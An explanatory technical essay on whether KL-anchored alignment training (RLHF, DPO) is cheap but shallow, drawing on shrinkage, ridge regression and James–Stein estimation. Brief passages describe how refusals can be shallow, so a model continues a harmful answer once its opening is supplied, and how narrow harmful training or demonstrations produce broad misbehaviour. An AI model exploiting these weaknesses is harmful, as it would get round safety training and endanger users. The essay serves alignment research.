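# Does anchoring to a pretrained model make alignment cheap but shallow?

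## What does it mean to anchor alignment to a pretrained model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the program's numerical weights, often billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. In alignment training, they adjust the same weights further so that the model behaves as they intend, for example by following instructions, staying truthful or refusing to help with a crime.

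Most alignment training leaves the model close to where it started. Sometimes developers penalise movement away from the starting point, but often the training is just too short and its updates too small to move the model far. An anchor is anything that holds the trained model near a fixed earlier one, called the reference model. Statisticians do something like this when they use shrinkage, which pulls an estimate toward a value chosen in advance. The estimate then needs less data, but it errs toward the chosen value. If anchored alignment training works the same way, the pull toward the reference model may both reduce the data it needs and make it shallow.

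### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and some facts about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, also named Bush, but it stopped after giving the dates of his two terms.

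Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to get from one behaviour to the other. People, or more recently other models, write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the data differ and the prompt's tokens usually do not count toward the loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way with about 13,000 prompts.

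They then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements of responses instead of the finished examples that fine-tuning needs. Contract labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score responses, so that the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. The language model then wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

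Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model and without sampling from the model during training. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability under the reference model. Let $s(y)$ be the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so that $s(y)$ is positive when training has made the response likelier than it was. For each prompt with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

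$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Training therefore raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, counting from where the reference model put them, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

### The explicit anchor

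The reference model appears in that loss because DPO solves the same problem as RLHF, and the problem has a penalty on distance in it. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and an old one $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that a model has only two possible responses to some dangerous request, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses 20% of the time and the trained model 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is

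$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.35 - 0.21 \approx 1.15.$$

Swapping the two models changes the divergence to about 1.36, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one. The divergence also depends on how rare the new behaviour was in the reference model. If the reference model had refused only 1% of the time, raising that to 90% would give a divergence of about 3.8, and if it had never refused, the divergence would be infinite.

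The anchored objective sets this quantity against reward. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts. The penalty strength $\beta$ is a price in reward per unit of divergence, and a larger $\beta$ makes a stronger anchor. Say that refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0. Going from 20% to 90% refusals then gains 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ the move costs about 0.11 and is plainly worth making. At $\beta = 1$ it costs 1.15, more than it earns, and the best model under the objective refuses only about 40% of the time. The training signal that favours refusal is identical in the two cases.

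In practice, the trainer estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses instead of summing over all possible ones. For each response the model in training writes, the trainer takes its log probability under that model, minus its log probability under the reference model, and subtracts $\beta$ times this difference from the reward. On average over samples, the difference equals the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model where the reward model's scores are accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The chapter on regularisation in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the signs of over-optimisation as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers.

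The reference model is often not the base model. InstructGPT's KL penalty measured divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model, and according to Lambert the usual reference is still a model that has already had instruction training, or sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly penalizes the move away from the base model during that stage, and the later penalty only keeps the model close to the fine-tuned one. If each new round uses the previous round's model as its reference, a model could in principle drift far from its base while incurring only a small penalty in each round. Ouyang and colleagues did try the base GPT-3 as the reference, while testing whether a stronger penalty would reverse the drops in public benchmark scores that RLHF had caused. The stronger penalty reduced reward considerably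 and never fully restored the scores, and the choice of reference made little difference. That is one test on one family of models from 2022, and its training was short enough that the two references may not have differed much.

### Implicit anchors

A model can stay close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. Training begins at the earlier model's weights and changes them slightly at each step, so a short run changes them little. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with settings from mild to aggressive. Until they overfit, the models stayed within a bounded KL divergence of their starting points. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, but fell less in the larger models.

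Step size matters as well as the number of steps. Lambert puts the usual learning rate for supervised fine-tuning at a tenth to a hundredth of the rate in pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each at a range of rates and compared them at equal training loss, when they had fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's. Part of the reason is that, along a single training step, the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the improvement in loss tails off. Many small steps therefore reach a given loss with less rotation than a few large ones.

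Another implicit anchor restricts which changes are possible. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that typically has less than 1% as many parameters as the model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics. They found that in standard settings adapters learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the base model's performance elsewhere. Later work suggests this is only a tendency. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) describes adapters that lag behind full fine-tuning and still forget a substantial amount. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) badly damaged models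 by training adapters on very small datasets for relatively few steps. They nearly eliminated the damage by adding an explicit KL penalty and text resembling the pretraining data. A small adapter limits the form a change can take, but the change can still have a large effect on outputs.

Training on the model's own samples is the implicit anchor that researchers argue about most. Reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it toward text it would hardly ever write. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them.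 They also proved, for an idealised setting with pass-or-fail rewards, that this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the successful model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In their language-model experiments, KL divergence on the new task accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.52, which would account for about a quarter of the variation.

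Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that training on the model's own samples is what prevents the forgetting. They reran one of the earlier comparisons, on tool use, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches for supervised fine-tuning. The model scored about one percentage point lower on the new task and about nine points higher on the old ones. A method that trains on the model's own samples also caused severe forgetting under poorly chosen settings, though it worked across a wider range of them. On this evidence, own-sample training makes it easier to stay close to the original model but is probably not necessary. Most of these experiments measure lost abilities, which leaves open whether a model that keeps its old abilities also keeps its old dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across situations, including those that alignment training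 did not cover.

### Cheap, and four ways to be shallow

"Cheap" here means that alignment training needs few examples, little human feedback or little computing. InstructGPT needed little of all three. Its supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and its reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The gap in computing has since narrowed. Lambert estimates that training after pretraining took about 5% of the total computing for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and says reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the computing frontier models need.

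However, the fact that alignment takes few resources compared with pretraining does not show that the anchor saved any. To show that, one has to know how much data the same behaviour would take with a weaker anchor or none. Taking few resources is also different from being shallow, though the literature on "superficial" alignment tends to conflate them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three findings that have been called superficial alignment: a few examples can adapt a model, changing a few parameters can, and a prompt alone sometimes can. The paper measures all three by the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a given score, and reports that as little as 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. Program length measures how little one has to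 add to the model, but not how well the resulting behaviour holds up, and "shallow" can mean any of four things about the latter.

- *Shallow in tokens*: training changes output probabilities mainly in the first few words of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes models whose probabilities late in a response remain close to the base model's. Such a model may open with a refusal, yet carry on a harmful answer if somebody else has written the opening.
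- *Shallow inside the model*: training changes only a few weights, or only a few directions in the model's internal activity. That activity is a long list of numbers at each layer, and a direction is one fixed pattern across the list.
- *Narrow in reach*: behaviour changes only in situations like those in the training data.
- *Easily undone*: far less training reverses the change than a comparable lasting change would need.

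These need not occur together. Adding the same small vector to a model's internal activity at every token of every conversation changes that activity along only one direction, but it may change behaviour everywhere. Something like this happens in emergent misalignment, which *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, or steering its internal activity, alters its conduct on unrelated questions. A few bad examples in the prompt can have the same effect without changing any weights. In that paper's tests, harmful answers presented as demonstrations raised broad misbehaviour by about 30 percentage points. Such a change is as shallow as possible inside the model, yet it affects behaviour widely. It is presumably also easy to undo by deleting the examples.

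The opposite mismatch also occurs. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the change in a network's weights predicted forgetting poorly, while KL divergence predicted it almost perfectly. Some large weight changes did not harm old skills, and some small ones did. Evidence for one kind of shallowness is therefore not enough to establish another, so the claim that anchored training is shallow has to be tested separately for each of the four kinds.

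Even if aligned models turned out to be shallow in all four ways, the anchor might not be the cause. Nearly every aligned model is anchored, so finding shallowness in one shows only that the two occur together. The data, the reward or the way networks learn in general might produce the same shallowness without an anchor. We therefore need to ask both whether the anchor reduces the amount of data alignment needs and whether it causes any of the four kinds of shallowness.

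## How does shrinkage toward a prior trade data for bias?

The simplest case of anchoring is estimating a single number. Suppose a developer wants to know the average rating $\theta$ that users would give to a certain kind of answer. The developer can collect $n$ ratings, which scatter around $\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and already has a guess $m$ from an earlier product. The mean of the new ratings, $\bar{x}$, equals $\theta$ on average but varies from sample to sample with variance $v = \sigma^2/n$. Using a weighted average of $\bar{x}$ and $m$ as the estimate reduces this variance.

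Bayesian statistics supplies a rule for the mixing. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about $\theta$ before seeing the data. Take a normal prior centred on $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, where a small $\tau^2$ means confidence in the guess. Up to constants, the log probability of a value $\theta$ given the data is then

$$-\frac{n(\bar{x}-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

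The first term penalises values far from the data and the second penalises values far from the guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate:

$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The prior counts as much as $\kappa$ observations, because the formula gives the same answer as averaging the $n$ real ratings with $\kappa$ invented ones, all equal to $m$.

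### What the guess costs

To see whether the mixing helps, split the error of the estimate into two parts:

$$\hat\theta - \theta = w(\bar{x}-\theta) + (1-w)(m-\theta).$$

The first part is sampling noise, which averages to zero. The second is bias: it has the same value in every sample, however the ratings happen to fall. When we square the sum and average over samples, the cross term vanishes, and with $g = m - \theta$ for the gap between the prior's centre and the truth, the expected squared error is

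$$(1-w)^2 g^2 + w^2 v.$$

Say that $n = 4$, $\kappa = 4$ and $v = 1$, so that $w$ is one half. The plain average has a squared error of 1. If the guess is off by 1, the mixed estimate has an error of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, half as much. If the guess is off by 3, the error is $2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$, and the developer would have done better to throw the guess away. The mixed estimate wins only while

$$g^2 < v\,\frac{1+w}{1-w},$$

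which is 3 in this example. So the guess may be off by about 1.7 before it does harm.

The table keeps $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\kappa = 4$ and varies the number of ratings.

| Ratings | Weight on the data | Error, plain average | Error, guess off by 1 | Error, guess off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
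| 396 | 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0108 |

With a guess that is off by 1, the error in every row equals that of the plain average with four more ratings. This is because the gap here equals the prior's own standard deviation $\tau$, so the error simplifies to $\sigma^2/(n+\kappa)$. A perfect guess saves more. With four ratings, it lowers the error to 0.25, which the plain average would need sixteen ratings to reach. A prior therefore reduces the data needed by a fairly fixed number of observations, which matters a great deal with four ratings and hardly at all with 396.

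The harm fades too. The bias is $\kappa g/(n+\kappa)$, so with a gap of 3 it falls from 1.5 at four ratings to 0.03 at 396. Statisticians say that the data wash out the prior. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) proves a general version for regression: when the penalty is negligible relative to the sample size, the penalised estimate behaves in the limit like the unpenalised one. (This gradual fading is typical of priors with a single peak, like the normal. With several peaks, a little data can shift the estimate from one peak to another.)

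A prior washes out only if its weight falls as data accumulate. If the weight is fixed, more data make the anchored estimate worse relative to one based on the data alone. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, work out the case of a target half a standard deviation (of single observations) from the truth. Averaging the data half and half with that target multiplies the squared error by 1.5 at 20 observations and by 6.5 at 100, because the noise shrinks but the bias doesn't. It is not obvious from the formula for a KL penalty whether the penalty acts like a fixed weight or like a fixed number of invented observations.

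### Many directions at once

A model has many adjustable numbers, and any given dataset pins down some combinations of them much better than others. Ridge regression extends the calculation to this case. It fits a linear model $y \approx X\beta$, in which each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one example, $y$ holds the outcomes and $\beta$ the coefficients. The standard version, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, reviews, penalises large coefficients and so shrinks them toward zero. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) uses a version that shrinks toward any chosen starting point $\beta_0$, by minimising

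$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\beta - \beta_0\|^2.$$

This is again a normal prior, now centred on $\beta_0$, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, the same quantity as $\kappa$.

The solution is easiest to read one direction at a time, where a direction is a fixed combination of coefficients. For each principal direction of the inputs, let $s$ be the data precision, the sum of the squared inputs along it. Ridge regression moves the estimate a fraction

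$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

of the way from its starting value to the value that fits the data best. For a plain average of $n$ observations, $s$ is just $n$, and the fraction is the old weight $w$. With $\lambda = 4$, a direction with precision 396 goes 99% of the way and a direction with precision 4 goes half way. A direction with no data at all stays where it started.

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* uses ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients to predict how their disease progresses. Two of the measurements, total cholesterol and "bad" cholesterol, tend to rise and fall together, so the data contain little information about their separate effects. A mild ridge penalty moved the coefficient on total cholesterol from −792 to −84 and cut its standard error from 416 to 44. The same penalty had much less effect on the coefficient for body mass index, which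 the data estimate precisely, moving it only from 520 to 490. By the chapter's estimate, the added bias nearly cancelled the benefit of the lower variance when predicting the patients' outcomes.

Directions without data matter most for the question of shallow alignment. For example, a linear model might score how strongly to refuse a request based on whether it mentions a weapon and whether it is rude. Suppose these two features always occur together in the training data, and the right score for such requests is 2 points higher than the model's starting score. The data then determine only the sum of the two coefficients. With a weak penalty, ridge regression raises each coefficient by 1, which leaves the difference between them at its starting value. A polite request about a weapon therefore gets half the intended change.

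Removing the penalty doesn't help. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the estimate approaches the solution nearest the starting point among those that fit the data, which still raises each coefficient by 1. Ordinary gradient descent from $\beta_0$ ends in the same place, because each step adds a combination of the training inputs and no such combination changes the difference between the coefficients. A new kind of example, such as a polite request about a weapon, would change it. So in a linear model, narrow reach can come from gaps in the data even without an explicit anchor, and weakening the anchor doesn't fix this. A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the result carries over only roughly, and probably best for short fine-tuning runs that change the weights little. But a model with billions of weights and only thousands of alignment examples surely has many directions in weight space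 about which the examples provide almost no information.

### Letting the data set the strength

So far someone has had to choose $\kappa$ or $\lambda$. Grimberg and colleagues show that the best weight to put on the anchor is $v/(v+g^2)$, and that this weight lowers the squared error by a fraction equal to itself. For the guess that was off by 3, the best weight is 0.1 and the error falls from 1 to 0.9. Even a bad anchor helps a little if its weight is small enough, and *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) finds the same for nonlinear models. Any weight above twice the best one does worse than no anchor. But calculating the best weight requires $g$, the anchor's error, and anyone who knew that would already know the answer.

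With three or more unknown quantities there is a way around this. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, considered $p$ unknown numbers with one measurement of each, all with independent normal noise of variance 1. Write $X$ for the list of measurements and $m$ for a list of guesses. Their estimator, which they wrote with all the guesses at zero, is

$$\hat\theta = m + \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\|X-m\|^2}\right)(X-m),$$

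where $\|X-m\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between measurements and guesses. They proved that for $p \geq 3$ its total expected squared error is below that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are and however poor the guesses. For one or two quantities, no estimator does at least as well as the raw measurements everywhere and better somewhere. At $p = 2$ the numerator is zero, and the formula just returns the measurements.

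The estimator works because noise alone contributes about $p$ to the squared distance between the measurements and the guesses, and the rest reflects how wrong the guesses are. Noise could explain one measurement far from its guess, but it is very unlikely to explain ten, so in that case the estimator pulls them less toward the guesses.

With $p = 10$ and every guess off by 1, the squared distance averages 20, and at that distance the estimator moves the measurements $8/20$, or 40%, of the way to the guesses. If every guess is off by 3, the squared distance averages 100 and the estimator moves them only 8% of the way. James and Stein's formula gives an error of about 0.62 per quantity in the first case and 0.93 in the second, compared with 1 for the raw measurements. The fixed half-and-half mixture from the earlier example had errors of 0.5 and 2.5. Setting the strength from the data therefore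 gives slightly more error than the fixed mixture when the guesses are good and much less when they are bad.

This guarantee covers only the total error. The same textbook chapter applies the estimator to partly artificial batting data for 18 baseball players. It predicts each player's average for the rest of the season by shrinking his average over his first 90 attempts toward the group's. This cut the total squared error by about half. But it moved Roberto Clemente's estimate from .333 to .279, further from the .346 he went on to hit. In 1,000 simulated seasons, the method did worse than the raw averages for the two best and two worst players, and Clemente's typical error rose from .049 to .077. A variant that limits how far any one estimate can move reduced his error to .056 and kept most of the overall gain.

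I would expect an analogous problem in alignment.

A base model may be close to right about grammar, facts and most ordinary requests, but far off on the few behaviours that alignment training is meant to change. Anchoring all of these with the same strength could reduce the average error and still leave the largest errors in those few behaviours.

### When the prior is nearly right, and when it isn't

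How much data a prior saves depends on how close it is to the truth, so a prior that works well for one problem can work badly for another. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, show this for estimating category frequencies, where a prior amounts to adding invented counts to each category. They simulated problems with 1,000 categories and samples of 10 to 10,000. Adding half a count or one count to every category worked very well when the true frequencies were fairly even. When a few categories accounted for nearly everything, the same priors failed completely and did worse than the raw frequencies. An estimator that set its shrinkage from the data did well in every scenario, and all the methods did well with large samples.

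The derivation also assumed that the data are right on average, which human ratings may not be. Suppose raters overrate confident answers by 2 points, while the prior is too high by only 1. At equal weights the bias is 1.5, less than the data alone would give. Collecting more ratings moves the bias back toward 2, because the prior then has less influence. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) states that when data come from the wrong population, a penalty reduces bias only if its target is closer to the truth than the unpenalised estimate is.

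Language models now supply priors of this kind. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) gave models the names and descriptions of a dataset's features and asked for a best guess and an uncertainty for each regression coefficient. They centred a normal prior on the guesses and compared its predictions with those of the best prior centred on zero. This tests how far knowledge from pretraining can replace data, although the priors are for regression coefficients rather than the model's own behaviour.

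One test used 1,434 home sales in New York City from May and June 2026, too recent for the model to have memorised. With 20 sales as training data, the elicited prior lowered the prediction error by 5.8%. The advantage fell to 3.4% at 35 sales and 2.2% at 50, and was gone by 100, as expected, because even a good prior matters less as data accumulate.

Across 18 further problems, again with 20 examples each, the elicited prior helped on six, hurt on four and made little difference on eight. Gains ranged from 1.7% to 7.4%, and losses from 8.8% to 57%. We would expect losses to be larger than gains if the error from bias grows with the square of the distance between the prior and the truth, though two of the four losses came on synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated. Averaging 20 answers got no closer to the truth than using one, because the errors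 were nearly the same each time. They were also nearly the same across two companies' models.

On an air-quality dataset, the prior raised the error by 17.5% with 20 examples and 5.3% with 50. Setting the prior's strength from the data cut the 17.5% increase to 4.3%. On the New York sales data, the same adjustment kept most of the prior's benefit, reducing the error by about 5.1% instead of 5.8%.

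## Is a KL penalty the same as a statistical prior?

With a normal prior, the best estimate is a weighted average of the data and the prior guess. The objective with a KL penalty also has an exact solution, and people call the pretrained model a prior mainly because of the form of that solution.

### The best model under the penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

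$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In words: take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and divide by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To check that no other model does better, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving

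$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to restate anchored training as imitating a target distribution, the reference model reweighted toward high-reward outputs.

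The target can be far from the reference. Suppose a reference model shows a wanted behaviour 10% of the time and an unwanted one 90% of the time, and the wanted behaviour earns 1 more unit of reward. The odds of the wanted behaviour start at 1 to 9, and the tilt multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the resulting share of wanted behaviour, both for this case and for one where it starts at one in a million.

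| $\beta$ | Wanted behaviour, from 10% | Wanted behaviour, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Raising a behaviour's probability from 10% to 100% gives a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.23 and the gain in reward is 0.9. Starting from one in a million, the divergence is 13.8, and the penalty of 1.38 exceeds the largest possible gain in reward. So a weak anchor can let training almost completely reverse a common behaviour while barely changing a very rare one.

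The value of $\beta$ means little by itself. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) points out that the optimal policy depends on reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) works out a case with $\beta = 0.001$, which it describes as a common setting. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy makes that response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

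### The pretrained model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood and renormalises. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ this way, treating the pretrained model as the prior over texts and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is therefore the probability that the text is inoffensive, and $\pi^*$ is exactly the pretrained model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

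Other values of $\beta$ raise that probability to the power $1/\beta$. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a reviewer who always passes the wanted behaviour and passes the unwanted one 37% of the time. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the reference model's behaviour conditional on one such reviewer passing it. At $\beta = 0.5$ two independent reviewers must pass it, and at $\beta = 0.1$ ten must. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the penalty as setting the strength of a Bayesian update, with no penalty corresponding to an infinitely strong update.

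The Bayesian reading is attractive largely because, without the KL penalty, training maximizes only expected reward, and the best model by that measure always writes the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring text lowers the expected reward. They cite earlier work in which training on reward made models less fluent and less varied, in tasks from translation to code generation.

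With the penalty, the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every text that has nonzero probability under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from a result of this kind that the penalty rules out collapse onto a single output. That is true, but a response that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than its rival will practically never be sampled. I think *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

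Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. But the identity above shows that the Bayesian and reinforcement learning descriptions of anchored training have the same optimum for a given reward and $\beta$.

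### What the reward does not distinguish

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds between the responses are the same as under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that this holds at every $\beta$. Weakening the anchor moves probability from low-reward responses to high-reward ones, but it doesn't change the proportions among responses with the same reward.

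For example, suppose we want the model to refuse a dangerous request. In 9% of its responses the reference model refuses because the rules forbid helping, and in 1% because somebody could get hurt. If the reward only checks whether the model refused, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy refuses almost always, but it still cites the rules about 90% of the time and the harm about 10%, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Whether this is a defect depends on what the model learned in pretraining, because the same property also preserves grammar and knowledge that nobody wanted to retrain.

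Training can also preserve these odds without an explicit penalty. Without a penalty, Shenfeld and colleagues' idealised training ends at the successful model closest to the starting model. That model is the starting model conditional on success, so it has the same odds among successful responses.

In practice, training can do worse than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They tried several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. All but one of the runs ended up with a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. In theory, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers, so unless those odds were already extreme, training failed to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues also count mode collapse as one way fine-tuned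 models depart from the Bayesian result.

Changing the reward can change the proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues gave each less likely correct answer a bonus equal to $\beta$ times its shortfall in log probability under the reference model. This exactly cancels the reference odds, so the optimum gives all correct answers the same probability. With this reward, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

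### More feedback does not wash out the anchor

Ordinary shrinkage fades as data accumulate. To compare it with the KL penalty, write the posterior after $n$ independent observations as

$$\text{posterior} \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times e^{\,n\,\times\,\text{average log likelihood}}.$$

This has the same form as the tilt, with the average log likelihood as the reward and $\beta = 1/n$. An ordinary prior therefore behaves like a KL penalty whose $\beta$ shrinks as observations come in. In the anchored objective, $\beta$ stays constant however much human feedback is collected, so the penalty keeps the same weight, whereas a fixed number of invented observations would count for less as data accumulated.

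More feedback sharpens the estimate of the reward. In the earlier example, the wanted behaviour starts at 10%, $\beta = 0.5$ and the true reward gap is 1. Under the usual model of labellers' choices, labellers prefer the wanted behaviour in 73% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23, and estimates within one standard error of the truth put the optimum between 34% and 56%. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to 44% to 46%. With unlimited comparisons, the optimum is 45%, so the model still misbehaves more often than not. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) lists the KL penalty as one source of algorithmic bias in standard RLHF.

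Removing the anchor's influence completely would not be an improvement, because as $\beta$ goes to zero the model collapses onto its highest-reward responses. The analogy with a prior fails here because the two distributions describe different things. A prior over a user rating describes uncertainty about one true number, and that uncertainty should narrow to a point as evidence accumulates. A language model's distribution over responses is its behaviour, which we want to stay varied for many prompts.

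Nor does the anchor have to be equally strong everywhere. Matrenok and colleagues analyse training that rewards a model if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They prove that its optimum is the ordinary one with a different penalty strength for each prompt,

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

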